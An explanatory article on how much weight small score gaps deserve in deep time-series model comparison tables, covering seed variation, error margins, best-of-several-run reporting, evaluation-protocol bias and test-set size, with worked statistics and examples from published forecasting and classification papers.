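# How much weight small gaps deserve in deep time-series model comparison tables

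## What a comparison table reports and what can move its numbers

A time series is a sequence of measurements in order of time, such as the hourly oil temperature of an electricity transformer or the acceleration of a wrist sampled ten times a second. A paper that proposes a new neural network architecture for such data usually includes a table that scores it and its rivals on a set of public datasets. The winner often leads by only 0.5 to 2 percent, and each score often comes from a single run, meaning one complete training of a model. Another run with a different seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the training data, would give a somewhat different score. A small gap between two scores therefore may not reflect a real difference between the architectures.

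### Forecasting tables

A forecasting model takes the values of a series over a fixed number of past time steps, the lookback window, and predicts its values over a fixed number of future ones, the horizon. Most benchmark series have several channels (quantities recorded together), and the model forecasts all of them.

The usual table has one column per architecture and one row for each combination of dataset and horizon, with the best score in bold. *Autoformer* (2021) uses this layout. It introduced a forecaster based on the Transformer, the attention-based network design behind language models. For five of its six datasets, the lookback window is 96 steps and the horizons are 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps. Those four horizons have become standard. *Informer* (2020), the paper that collected the ETT data, had used horizons between 24 and 960 steps that varied by dataset.

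The datasets are few, and the same ones recur from paper to paper. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, give these sizes for the most common:

| Dataset | What it records | Interval | Channels | Time steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | Load and oil temperature of electricity transformers | 1 hour | 7 | 17,420 |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 | The same quantities, sampled more often | 15 minutes | 7 | 69,680 |
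| Electricity | Consumption of 321 customers | 1 hour | 321 | 26,304 |
| Traffic | Road occupancy on San Francisco Bay Area freeways | 1 hour | 862 | 17,544 |
| Weather | Meteorological readings in Germany | 10 minutes | 21 | 52,696 |
| Exchange | Exchange rates of eight countries | 1 day | 8 | 7,588 |

All four ETT (Electricity Transformer Temperature) datasets come from just two transformers in two Chinese counties. The Electricity, Traffic and Exchange versions go back to *Modeling Long- and Short-Term Temporal Patterns with Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which released its processed data. Datasets with the same name can contain different data. "Weather" in *Informer* covers nearly 1,600 locations in the United States from 2010 to 2013, while in *Autoformer* it comes from a single German source in 2020.

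Two error measures fill the cells, mean squared error (MSE) and mean absolute error (MAE). Lower is better for both:

$$\text{MSE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat y_i)^2,\qquad \text{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|y_i-\hat y_i|$$

Here $y_i$ is a true value, $\hat y_i$ is its forecast, and $n$ is the total number of values forecast in the test period, the final part of the series, which is held out from training. The evaluation code slides the lookback window and horizon through this period one step at a time, makes a forecast at each position, and averages the errors over positions, steps and channels. In *TFB*, a forecasting benchmark, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024) give ETTh2 a test period of 2,880 hours. A horizon of 336 then allows 2,545 positions, so one reported number averages nearly six million squared errors. Because the windows overlap heavily, these errors carry far less information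 than the same number of independent errors would.

An MSE of 0.4 on these datasets has no physical unit. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026), which still uses the ETT and Weather data with the four standard horizons, describes the convention. It subtracts each channel's training-period mean, divides by the channel's training-period standard deviation, and computes all errors on the rescaled values. A forecaster that always output the training mean would therefore score an MSE of about 1 if the test period resembled the training period. An MSE of 0.4 corresponds to a typical error of $\sqrt{0.4}\approx 0.632$ training standard deviations.

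MSE and MAE can rank models differently. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, include an illustrative table of three recent methods. On ETTm1 at horizon 96, the MSEs are 0.311, 0.312 and 0.312, and the method with the lowest MSE has the highest MAE. They ask what has really improved when a model lowers its MSE by 0.003.

Many tables also have a line that counts bold entries without regard to the size of the gaps. In the single-channel table of *Informer*, the Informer model has 32 wins out of 50. One of them is an MSE of 0.117 against 0.119 on Weather at 24 steps. DeepAR, an older recurrent forecaster, wins by 0.204 against 0.238 on electricity data at 48 steps, and the two wins count equally.

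### Classification tables

In time series classification, each case is a whole series with a label, and the model predicts the labels of series it has not seen. A case might be a few seconds of smartwatch data, labeled with the stroke a badminton player made. The standard score is accuracy, the share of test cases the model labels correctly.

Two archives supply most of the datasets. The UCR archive, named after the University of California, Riverside, holds univariate (one-channel) datasets. It started with 16 in 2002 and grew to 128 in 2018 (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, *The UCR Time Series Archive*, 2018). The UEA archive, named after the University of East Anglia, holds multivariate datasets. It started with 30 in 2018 (Bagnall, Dau and colleagues, *The UEA multivariate time series classification archive, 2018*, 2018) and grew to 133 in 2026 (Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues, *The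 Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning*, 2026). Multivariate tables published before the expansion use the original 30 or a subset of them.

Every dataset comes with one fixed split into training and test cases. Dau and colleagues defend this choice, which many critics had attacked. With a fixed split and a deterministic algorithm, anyone who can't reproduce a published accuracy exactly knows that something is wrong. With random splits, a slightly lower accuracy could be due to a bug or to chance. The drawback of a fixed split is that every paper reports results on the same test cases, and some test sets are tiny. In the UEA archive, they range from 15 cases to 25,000.

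### What "1 percent" means

A percentage point is a difference between two percentages, so a rise in accuracy from 90% to 91% is one percentage point. A relative percent measures a change as a fraction of the starting value, so a drop in MSE from 0.400 to 0.396 is one relative percent. Forecasting papers mostly use relative percents. *Autoformer*, for example, claims a "38% relative improvement" in its abstract. Classification papers mostly compare accuracies in percentage points, but both kinds of paper tend to use just "%". "Improves accuracy by 1%" could therefore mean a rise from 65% to either 66% or 65.65%.

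Two rows, both invented, will serve for calculation:

| Invented row | Older model | Newer model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting, MSE | 0.400 | 0.396 | 0.004, one relative percent |
| Classification, accuracy on 300 test cases | 90% (270 correct) | 91% (273 correct) | One percentage point, three cases |

Either row could truthfully be reported as "1 percent better", but the errors shrink by different amounts. In the forecasting row, the typical error falls from 0.632 to 0.629 standard deviations. This is only about half a percent, because MSE squares the errors. In the classification row, the newer model makes 27 mistakes where the older one made 30, which is 10 percent fewer.

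The value of a percentage point of accuracy depends on the starting accuracy. Going from 98% to 99% halves the number of mistakes, while going from 65% to 66% removes one mistake in 35, or about 3%. Published scores collected by Middlehurst and colleagues include examples of both. On ArticularyWordRecognition, which tests whether a model can tell which of 25 words a speaker is pronouncing from tongue and lip movements, the ensemble HIVE-COTE 2.0 reaches 99.3% and the Transformer ConvTran 98.3%. The test set has 300 cases, so the ensemble gets two wrong and ConvTran five. That is 60% fewer mistakes, but a difference of only three cases. On FaceDetection, a two-class problem on brain recordings where guessing would give about 50%, HIVE-COTE 2.0 scores 66.0% and ConvTran 67.2%. ConvTran gets about 42 more of the 3,524 cases right, but this is less than 4% fewer mistakes.

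Rounding can also change the size of small gaps in MSE. The smallest relative improvement that Zeng and colleagues list is 0.80%, for ETTh1 at horizon 96, but the printed MSEs, 0.374 and 0.376, give 0.53%. At three decimals, a printed gap of 0.002 could have been anything between 0.001 and 0.003 before rounding.

### What a plus-or-minus may mean

Some tables print a margin after each score, as in 0.314 ± 0.004. This margin has at least three common meanings, though readers tend to take it as the range that contains the true value. Its size depends a good deal on which meaning is used.

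Suppose a forecaster scores 0.310, 0.314 and 0.318 in three runs that differ only in the seed, for a mean of 0.314. The standard deviation over the runs, or seed standard deviation, is $s = 0.004$, which is how far a single run typically lands from the average. The standard error of the mean is $s/\sqrt{3}\approx 0.0023$, which is how far an average of three runs typically lands from the average of very many. A 95% confidence interval for that long-run average is about ± 0.010. Its half-width is the standard error times 4.30, a multiplier from Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom that allows for how poorly three runs estimate the standard deviation. A table could therefore correctly report ± 0.002, ± 0.004 or ± 0.010 for the same three runs. More runs shrink the standard error and the confidence interval, while the standard deviation settles near a fixed value. If the caption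 does not name the kind of margin and the number of runs, readers have to guess both.

The meaning of an error margin also depends on what was repeated to calculate it. A margin over seeds on one fixed test set doesn't account for the choice of test cases, whereas a margin over different splits of the data partly does. A margin over different horizons measures something different. Many papers print no margin in the main table. *Autoformer* repeats every experiment three times but gives the standard deviations in an appendix. Of 155 papers on multivariate classification that Middlehurst and colleagues surveyed, 17 reported averages over several seeds or runs on the same split, most of them in 2025, and 26 reported some form of repeated splitting.

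### Three claims a gap might support

The narrowest claim is that one trained network, which scored 91%, is better than another, which scored 90%. This is true on the 300 test recordings, where the first classified 273 correctly and the second 270. But the labels of those recordings are already known, so the claim matters only if it extends to new recordings from the same source. The 300 recordings are then a sample, and another 300 might have favoured the other network.

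Scores on small test sets can be fragile. Dau and colleagues describe how another researcher recomputed their published results for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which involves no random choices, and found accuracies that differed by as much as 6% on some datasets. The results differed because one copy of the data had six decimal places and the other had eight. Often, the predicted label had changed for a single test case.

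A paper about architectures needs a stronger claim, because training can produce many different networks from one architecture. The claim that an architecture is better on a dataset covers all of those networks, but a single run produces only one. The result therefore depends on the random seed as well as the choice of test cases. If each row of a table rests on a single run, readers cannot tell whether a model scored higher because of a better design or a luckier seed.

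Most readers also conclude that the architecture is better in general, and whether a table supports that depends on the choice of datasets. Chen, Keogh and colleagues (2015), in *UCR Time Series Classification Archive*, trace the archive largely to frustration with papers that tested on a single dataset and implied that the result would generalize. Dau and colleagues used a deliberately useless method to show how selected datasets can mislead. They removed the first quarter of every series, compared the rest by ordinary Euclidean distance, and drew up a table of real results from 20 datasets on which this beat using the full series every time. Over the 85 datasets then in the archive, the method won on 19 and lost or drew on 66.

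The choice of datasets can affect a comparison even when nobody cherry-picks. The 54 multivariate classification papers from 2025 in the survey by Middlehurst and colleagues used between 4 and 30 datasets, with an average of about 19. Testing on a whole archive is better, but an archive is not a random sample of the world's time series either. More than three quarters of the datasets in the enlarged multivariate collection record body signals or motion. Forecasting benchmarks draw on an even narrower range of sources. Four of their datasets come from the same two electricity transformers in China, so a model that happens to suit those transformers gains an advantage on all four.

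### Bias from the evaluation protocol

Researchers can average out the luck in seeds, test cases and datasets by drawing enough of them. The evaluation protocol sets how the data is split, how much tuning each model gets, how long its lookback window is, how its final version is chosen and how it is scored. If these rules favour one model, they favour it in every run, so extra runs make the estimate more precise but don't remove the bias.

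A single line of test code can make a comparison unfair. Some test programs process forecasts in batches and discard the last batch if it is incomplete. Qiu and colleagues measured the effect on ETTh2 for PatchTST, a Transformer forecaster. The MSE is 0.4203 with a batch size of 1, which discards nothing, and 0.4138 with a batch size of 32, which discards the last 17 forecast windows. The same trained model's error is therefore 1.5% lower in relative terms, a larger difference than the whole gap in the invented forecasting row. Repetition also cannot correct for test-set selection, in which researchers choose the configuration or the stopping point of training by the score on the same test set they use for their reported results.

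Researchers can disagree about whether two models competed on equal terms. Zeng and colleagues gave their linear models a lookback window of 336 steps and the Transformers 96. They argued that linear models underfit on short windows and Transformers overfit on long ones, so each kind got the length that suited it. That is a defensible way to compare two families at their best. Such choices could account for part of their larger gaps, of 20 to 50 relative percent, without changing the ranking, but a much smaller effect could erase the 0.80% gap on ETTh1. That entry compares the best of three linear variants with a score copied from the paper on FEDformer, the strongest of the Transformers. Readers cannot tell from the table alone how much of the gap comes from the architecture, the longer window, or having three attempts.

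## How far scores move when only the random seed changes

### What the seed controls

The seed is the starting point for the random number generator, which usually determines the initial weights, the data order and every other random choice in a run. In many networks, those choices include dropout, which switches off a random subset of units at every training step.

Scores differ between seeds because each run starts from different weights and, for most networks, ends with different weights too. The training error is often about the same, but the resulting networks make slightly different forecasts. Early stopping, which ends training once the error on held-out validation data stops falling, can add to the difference, since one run may stop after six passes through the data and another after nine. Even a fixed seed doesn't always reproduce a score, because graphics processors can add numbers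 in a different order each time, and the tiny rounding differences can grow over thousands of training steps.

Scores vary much more across seeds for some architectures than for others. In *Position*, a critique of forecasting benchmarks, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) trained five forecasters with three seeds each. One was DLinear, a linear model from Zeng and colleagues. Its training error has a single minimum, so long enough runs end up close together. On the Weather dataset, averaged over the four standard horizons, DLinear's mean MSE across seeds is 0.2442 and its best is 0.2441. TimeMixer, a neural network that mixes patterns at several time scales, has a mean of 0.2313 and a best of 0.2248, which is 2.8% lower.

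### The standard error of a gap

Suppose two models have the same seed standard deviation $s$, and each is run once. The variances of independent scores add, so the standard error of the gap is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}}=\sqrt{s^2+s^2}=\sqrt{2}\,s\approx 1.41\,s$$

If each score is an average over $n$ runs, it becomes

$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}}=\frac{\sqrt{2}\,s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In the invented forecasting row, the older model has an MSE of 0.400 and the newer one 0.396. With $s = 0.005$, the standard error of the difference between two single runs is 0.0071, and the gap of 0.004 is just over half of that. If the scores follow a normal distribution, two runs of the same architecture would differ by at least 0.004 about 57% of the time. If the newer architecture really were better by 0.004 on average, it would still lose about 29% of single-run comparisons. Three runs per model reduce the standard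 error to 0.0041, and ten runs reduce it to 0.0022.

These formulas need a value for $s$, which also has to come from repeated runs, and a few runs estimate it poorly. For normally distributed scores, the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs between these multiples of the estimate:

| Runs | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.28 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.87 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.83 |

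If three runs give an estimated seed standard deviation of 0.005, the true value could be anywhere from 0.0026 to 0.031. The invented gap would be about one standard error at the low end of that range and less than a tenth of one at the high end. Three runs with similar scores are therefore weak evidence that a model is stable.

### Measured variation in forecasting

Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Guided Dynamic Patch Segmentation for Time Series Transformers*, introduced EntroPE, a Transformer that cuts a series into pieces of varying length at the points where it becomes hard to predict. They trained it with five seeds at a single configuration for all datasets and horizons. The table gives the mean MSE and the standard deviation over the seeds:

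| Dataset | Horizon 96 | Horizon 192 | Horizon 336 | Horizon 720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.385 ± 0.004 | 0.430 ± 0.001 | 0.460 ± 0.004 | 0.468 ± 0.013 |
| ETTh2 | 0.333 ± 0.005 | 0.409 ± 0.007 | 0.405 ± 0.004 | 0.442 ± 0.012 |
| ETTm1 | 0.344 ± 0.006 | 0.384 ± 0.003 | 0.413 ± 0.007 | 0.473 ± 0.006 |
| ETTm2 | 0.189 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.005 | 0.336 ± 0.007 | 0.432 ± 0.010 |
| Weather | 0.172 ± 0.001 | 0.217 ± 0.000 | 0.273 ± 0.001 | 0.346 ± 0.001 |

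On the four ETT datasets, the median standard deviation is about 1.6% of the MSE. A gap between two single runs would then have a standard error of about 2.3%, which is larger than the 0.5 to 2% by which winners often lead. ETTh1 at horizon 720 is the noisiest entry, where the gap's standard error is 0.018, or 3.9%. On Weather at the same horizon, it is about 0.0014, or 0.4%. A gap of 1% of the MSE would therefore be a quarter of a standard error on ETTh1 and about two and a half standard errors on Weather.

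Dataset size may be part of the reason, since Weather has three times as many time steps as ETTh1. It can't be the whole reason, because ETTm2 has more time steps than Weather and is still noisy. The standard deviations are rough estimates. The 95% interval for the 0.013 on ETTh1 is 0.008 to 0.037.

Abeywickrama and colleagues also ran an ablation, which removes parts of a model to see what each contributes, with one seed per variant. On ETTm1 at horizon 336, the full model has an MSE of 0.393, and a variant that treats every time step as its own piece has 0.401, about 2% higher. If the seed standard deviation is 0.007, as in the five-seed experiment, the standard error of the difference is 0.0099. This is larger than the 0.008 gap, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

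Averaging over horizons makes the score steadier, because each horizon has its own training run. If the four runs for ETTh1 vary independently, the standard deviations in the table imply a standard deviation of 0.0036 for the four-horizon average, far below the 0.013 at horizon 720. Abeywickrama and colleagues report almost the same figure, 0.004, in their main comparison, which uses three seeds and separately tuned settings.

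That comparison contains two gaps of the size in question. EntroPE's closest rival on both ETTh1 and ETTh2 is TimeMosaic, another Transformer that varies the length of its pieces:

| Dataset | EntroPE, MSE | TimeMosaic, MSE | Gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.427 ± 0.004 | 0.437 ± 0.004 | 2.3% | 3.1 |
| ETTh2 | 0.369 ± 0.005 | 0.375 ± 0.002 | 1.6% | 1.9 |

With three runs per model, a gap must exceed 2.78 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 1.96 for many runs, because so few runs give a poor estimate of $s$. The gap on ETTh1 is just above this threshold, although rounding in the printed standard deviations could change that. The gap on ETTh2 is below it.

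*Correction-space Cross-variate Interaction for Test-time Adaptation in Time Series Forecasting* (Deng, Pechenizkiy and Deng, 2026) tests CoRE, a method that adds a small correction module to a trained forecaster and keeps updating the module as new observations arrive. The tests used ten seeds and covered seven forecasters, six datasets and four horizons, for a total of 168 settings. The forecasters' weights stayed fixed, so the standard deviations across seeds reflect only variation from the module. Retraining the forecasters as well could add more variation.

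The largest of the 168 standard deviations, on ETTm1 at horizon 192, is 0.0130, or 3.1% of the MSE. A small standard deviation can still matter where errors are low. For DLinear on Exchange at horizon 96, the standard deviation is 0.0041, which is 5.8% of the MSE of 0.0706.

CoRE and EntroPE are noisy on different entries. On ETTh1 at horizon 720, the noisiest case for EntroPE, CoRE's standard deviations range from 0.0015 to 0.0041. On Weather at horizon 192, where EntroPE hardly varies, CoRE with PatchTST as the forecaster has a standard deviation of 0.0030, or 1.7%. One model's standard deviation across seeds is therefore only a rough guide to another's on the same data.

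Seed variation can also explain some of the gaps in CoRE's results, but not others. With DLinear on ETTh1 at horizon 96, CoRE has an average MSE of 0.4916, and COSA, the older correction module it builds on, has 0.4922. If COSA varies as much as CoRE, the standard error of the difference, with ten runs each, is 0.0014, more than twice the gap. On ETTh2 at horizon 336, CoRE has 0.2171 and COSA has 0.2521. This gap is nearly 30 times the standard error, which is about 0.0012.

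Scores that combine many datasets can be steadier still. *TinyCast* (Steinhauser, 2026) describes a forecaster with only 146,505 parameters that predicts new series without further training. The model first computes the main periods of a series, such as a daily cycle, with a fixed formula. Retraining it without this step worsened its overall point accuracy by 0.0071, about eight times the spread across three seeds, so the spread is about 0.0009. The score is relative to a simple seasonal forecast, which counts as 1, so seeds move it by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The step very probably helps, but three seeds leave some doubt. If the spread is a standard deviation, the upper end of its 95% interval is about 0.0056. At that value, the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of 0.0079, which is larger than the 0.0071 gap.

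### Reporting the best of several runs

Some papers train a model several times and report only the best run. This makes the score look better than a typical run, and more so the more runs there are. For normally distributed scores, the best of $k$ runs lies this far beyond the mean on average:

| Runs | Expected advantage of the best run |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 $s$ |
| 3 | 0.85 $s$ |
| 5 | 1.16 $s$ |
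| 10 | 1.54 $s$ |

Suppose the newer model in the invented row is only as good as the older one, with a true mean MSE of 0.400 and $s = 0.005$. The best of three runs would then score 0.3958 on average, slightly better than the 0.396 in the table. A researcher could produce the whole gap by reporting the best of three runs for the new model and copying a typical score for the old one.

The ETTh2 results in the first version of the paper by Brigato and colleagues, from February 2025, show the effect in real data. They tuned each model separately for the comparison and then trained it with three seeds. The scores are averages over the four standard horizons:

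| Model | Mean MSE | Best MSE | Best below mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeMixer | 0.3744 | 0.3684 | 1.6% |
| TimeXer | 0.3770 | 0.3746 | 0.6% |
| iTransformer | 0.3784 | 0.3742 | 1.1% |
| PatchTST | 0.3793 | 0.3736 | 1.5% |

The four means lie within 1.3% of each other, which is about as much as a model gains when its best score replaces its mean. PatchTST ranks last by mean but second by best score, while TimeXer ranks second by mean but last by best score. Comparing each model's best score in turn with the other models' means would put three of the four in first place, and TimeXer would miss it by 0.0002. The best score uses the best seed at each horizon separately, so it may combine runs with different seeds.

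Best-run reporting also favors models with unstable training. DLinear, the fifth model in the experiment, is far behind on ETTh2 with a mean MSE of 0.4849, and its best score is only 0.2% lower because its runs hardly differ. When a table reports best scores instead of means, a model whose scores vary more can therefore move ahead of one with the same or a slightly better mean.

EntroPE includes an earlier table that reports the model's best seed beside results for older competing models copied from another paper. In that table, the model's average MSE across horizons on ETTh1 is 0.417. In the current main table, which averages three seeds, it is 0.427, or 2.4% higher. Seed choice can't explain the whole increase, because at horizon 336 the MSE rises from 0.429 to 0.459, more than seven times the standard deviation in the five-seed experiment. The training setup probably changed as well.

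Means can also mislead, because a single failed run can dominate them. On Exchange at horizon 336, TimeMixer's best MSE over three seeds is 1.58, but its mean is 134,815. If only one run failed, its MSE was about 404,000. This one mean raises TimeMixer's average over all 14 datasets in the experiment to 2,408, while the other four models average below 0.8.

Brigato and colleagues describe TimeMixer as the only model that had trouble converging, but their results contain milder cases. On an air quality dataset from Beijing at horizon 96, PatchTST has a mean MSE of 1.667 and a best of 0.518, so at least one of its three runs went badly wrong. The formulas based on a normal distribution don't apply to such results. The mean is a poor guide to a typical run, and the best score hides the failed ones. Reporting all three scores would show both how a typical run performs and that training sometimes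 fails.

### Repeated runs in time series classification

Classification researchers began repeating runs earlier. In *Deep learning for time series classification* (2019), Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues trained nine kinds of network on the 85 datasets then in the UCR archive, ten times per dataset with different initial weights, and compared the average accuracies. The nine included two convolutional networks that became standard baselines, the fully convolutional network (FCN) and the residual network (ResNet), which adds shortcut connections between layers.

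In *Deep Neural Network Ensembles for Time Series Classification* (2019), the same group compared ten ResNets that differed only in their initial weights. Their scores did not differ significantly across the archive, yet an ensemble that averaged their predictions did better. The ten networks must therefore have made different mistakes, since averaging identical predictions changes nothing.

The seed can matter on a single dataset even though it makes no significant difference across the archive. A network that is lucky on one dataset may be unlucky on the next, and averaging over 85 datasets hides most of this variation. If the seed standard deviation were one percentage point on every dataset and the runs were independent, the average accuracy would have a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{85}\approx 0.11$ percentage points. Two models run once per dataset could then differ by about 0.15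 points on average through luck alone, compared with 1.4 points on any one dataset. A gap of half a percentage point would therefore mean much more in the average than on a single dataset.

The ensemble result also suggests that when a table compares an ensemble with single networks, part of the ensemble's lead may come from training ten networks instead of one, and the competing models could have been ensembled too.

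### Variation beyond the seed

A margin calculated from runs with different seeds covers only the variation that the seed causes. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured several sources of variation separately on image, language and molecular biology tasks. The split of examples between training and testing affected scores more than the initial weights did. Chance in the search for good hyperparameters (settings the researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate) affected scores about as much as the initial weights. They recommend varying as many of these sources as possible between runs, because varying only the initialization underestimates the uncertainty.

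None of their tasks involved time series, and the proportions may be different there. Forecasters can't reshuffle the data freely either, because the test period has to come after the training period. But the general problem also appears in forecasting. Abeywickrama and colleagues report four different results for EntroPE on ETTh2 at horizon 336:

| Experiment | Seeds | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation, full model | One | 0.355 |
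| Main comparison, tuned settings | Mean of three | 0.387 |
| Earlier comparison | Best seed | 0.392 |
| One configuration for all datasets | Mean of five | 0.405 |

The highest score is 14% above the lowest, while the standard deviation across seeds in the five-seed experiment is 0.004, or 1%. Most of the difference must therefore come from the settings, so ±0.004 greatly understates the full uncertainty of EntroPE's score on this task.

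### Whether paired comparisons avoid the problem

Researchers who propose an improvement to existing models can reply that all of this exaggerates the uncertainty. If they compare each model with its own improved version, much of the variation affects both scores and cancels. When the two scores have a correlation of $r$, the standard error of the gap for single runs becomes

$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}}=s\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

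At $r = 0$ this reduces to the earlier formula, and at $r = 0.9$ the standard error falls from 1.41 $s$ to 0.45 $s$. A small gap can then be much more convincing than the separate error margins suggest.

Using the same seed for both models doesn't guarantee that their scores will be highly correlated. If the architectures differ, the same random numbers fill weight matrices of different shapes, so the two networks start from unrelated weights. They may still see the training data in the same order, but that may not make their scores move together, so the correlation has to be estimated from the scores themselves.

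Pairing works best when the two versions share trained weights. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that make forecasters less sensitive to faulty sensors, pairing each with the plain version of the same architecture. One method, randomized smoothing, averages a finished model's forecasts over slightly altered inputs, so it needs no new training. Adversarial training needs a new run because it trains the model on inputs altered to increase its error. Its gap from the plain version can therefore still include seed variation, even though the architecture, datasets and simulated faults match.

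*ECHO* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) corrects the forecasts of large pretrained models using similar past episodes and the models' own earlier errors. The pretrained models are the same with and without the correction, so the gap contains no variation from training them. ECHO lowered the MSE in all 45 combinations of five models and nine datasets, by 0.3% to 34%.

ECHO's 45 wins out of 45 are not independent, because all five models forecast the same nine test periods and four of the datasets come from the same two electricity transformers. If they were independent and ECHO had no effect, the probability of winning all 45 would be about 1 in 35 trillion. Counting the ETT datasets as one source and ignoring the number of models leaves six wins out of six, which has a probability of 1 in 64. This is still decent evidence of a real improvement, though far weaker than 45 independent wins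 would be.

The consistent direction of the results supports the claim that ECHO usually helps, but not every individual gap. On ETTh1, the pretrained model Sundial improves from 0.337 to 0.336, and much of that difference could be due to rounding alone. A consistent direction also can't reveal a bias that affects every pair in the same way. ECHO learns from each dataset's training data and from forecast errors as they become known during the test period, while the uncorrected models learn from neither. The 45 wins show that this extra information is useful, but only a comparison in which both methods receive the same information could show whether ECHO uses it better than another correction method.

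## What the size and independence of the test set allow

Training a model ten times averages out the effect of the random seed, but all ten runs are scored on the same test cases. If the test set has only 15 cases, the average is still based on those 15.

### The standard error of an accuracy

Suppose a trained classifier labels new cases correctly at a true rate of $p$, and the test set holds $n$ independent cases. Each case scores 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, which gives a variance of $p(1-p)$. Averaging over $n$ cases divides the variance by $n$, so the standard error of the accuracy is

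$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In the invented classification row, an accuracy of 90% on 300 cases has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, more than the whole one-point gap. The table applies the formula to real test sets from the UEA archive, with the sizes that Bagnall and colleagues list:

| Test set | Cases | One case, in points | SE at 50% accuracy | SE at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
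| AtrialFibrillation, StandWalkJump | 15 | 6.7 | 12.9 | 7.7 |
| FingerMovements, MotorImagery | 100 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| ArticularyWordRecognition | 300 | 0.33 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| PenDigits | 3,498 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

On a 15-case test set, two single runs either tie or differ by at least 6.7 points. A model that gets nine of the 15 right scores 60%, and the exact 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from 32% to 84%.

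These are the extremes, but most of the archive is closer to the small end. The median test set has 180 cases, which gives a standard error of 2.2 points at 90% accuracy. The version of a dataset that a paper used is also worth checking, because the test set size can differ between versions. ERing, a set of finger postures, has 30 test cases in the 2018 list and 270 in *Benchmarking Multivariate Time Series Classification Algorithms* (2020). At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 5.5 points with 30 cases and 1.8 points with 270.

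### Two classifiers on the same cases

Pairing also reduces how much the gap depends on which test cases were chosen, because both models tend to get the hard ones wrong. Cases that both models get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to the gap, so only the cases that exactly one model gets right give evidence about which is better.

Let $b$ be the number of cases that only the newer model gets right, and $c$ the number that only the older one gets right. The gap is $g=(b-c)/n$, the share of cases on which exactly one is right is $q=(b+c)/n$, and the standard error of the gap is

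$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}}=\sqrt{\frac{q-g^2}{n}}$$

If $q$ is 6% in the invented row, the standard error of the gap is about 1.4 points. It would have been 2.4 points if each model had been tested on its own set of 300 cases. Pairing helps a lot, but the one-point gap is still smaller than its standard error.

McNemar's test turns this into a p-value. If the models are equally accurate, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. With many disagreements, the statistic $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. *Comparison of ontology alignment systems across single matching task* (2017) puts the minimum for this approximation at 25 disagreements and recommends exact binomial probabilities below that.

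Six percent of 300 cases is 18 disagreements. A lead of three cases requires an odd number of disagreements, so this example uses 17, split 10 to 7. The exact p-value is 0.63, so equally accurate models would show a gap at least this large in nearly two thirds of such samples. With 18 disagreements, the better model would have to win at least 14 to reach significance at the 5% level, a lead of ten cases, or 3.3 points.

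Papers rarely publish the predictions needed to count disagreements, but a table alone can sometimes rule out significance. For a given lead, the p-value is lowest when the weaker model is correct in none of the disagreements. A 5–0 split has a p-value of 0.063 and a 6–0 split has one of 0.031, so a lead of fewer than six cases cannot be significant at the 5% level. Six cases equal 40 percentage points on a 15-case test set, 6 points on 100 cases and 2 points on 300. On ArticularyWordRecognition, HIVE-COTE 2.0 leads ConvTran by one point, or three cases, so the p-value is at least 0.25.

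For larger test sets, the reader has to judge how often the models disagree. ConvTran's lead of about 42 cases on FaceDetection would be significant only if the cases that just one of the two models got right made up at most 13% of the 3,524. Each model is wrong on about a third of the cases, so their mistakes would have to overlap heavily.

### How many cases a small gap needs

The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true gap that a test at the 5% level finds with 80% probability. Turning the formula around gives the number of cases that a gap of $g$ requires:

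$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(q-g^2)}{g^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% probability. Rounded results for three rates of disagreement are:

| Disagreement, $q$ | Gap of 0.5 points | Gap of 1 point | Gap of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9,400 | 2,300 | 580 |
| 6% | 18,800 | 4,700 | 1,200 |
| 12% | 37,700 | 9,400 | 2,300 |

Detecting the one-point gap in the invented row therefore requires about 4,700 cases, and only one UEA test set, InsectWingbeat, is that large. With 300 cases, the minimum detectable difference is about four points. Exact calculations give the same figure. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for checking language models for bias, reports that with 20 disagreements, the true split must be 80% to 20% to reach 80% power (the probability of detecting a real difference). On 300 cases, that split gives one model a lead of 12 cases, or four points.

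A test set that is too small also exaggerates the gaps it detects. If the newer model in the invented row really is one point better, a test on 300 cases has only about an 11% chance of reaching significance. The measured gap would have to be nearly three points to be significant, which would overstate the improvement about threefold. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) works through a similar example from language processing, where 500 test cases give a power of about 25% and 2,000 give nearly 80%. It advises distrusting even significant differences when the test has only 500 cases.

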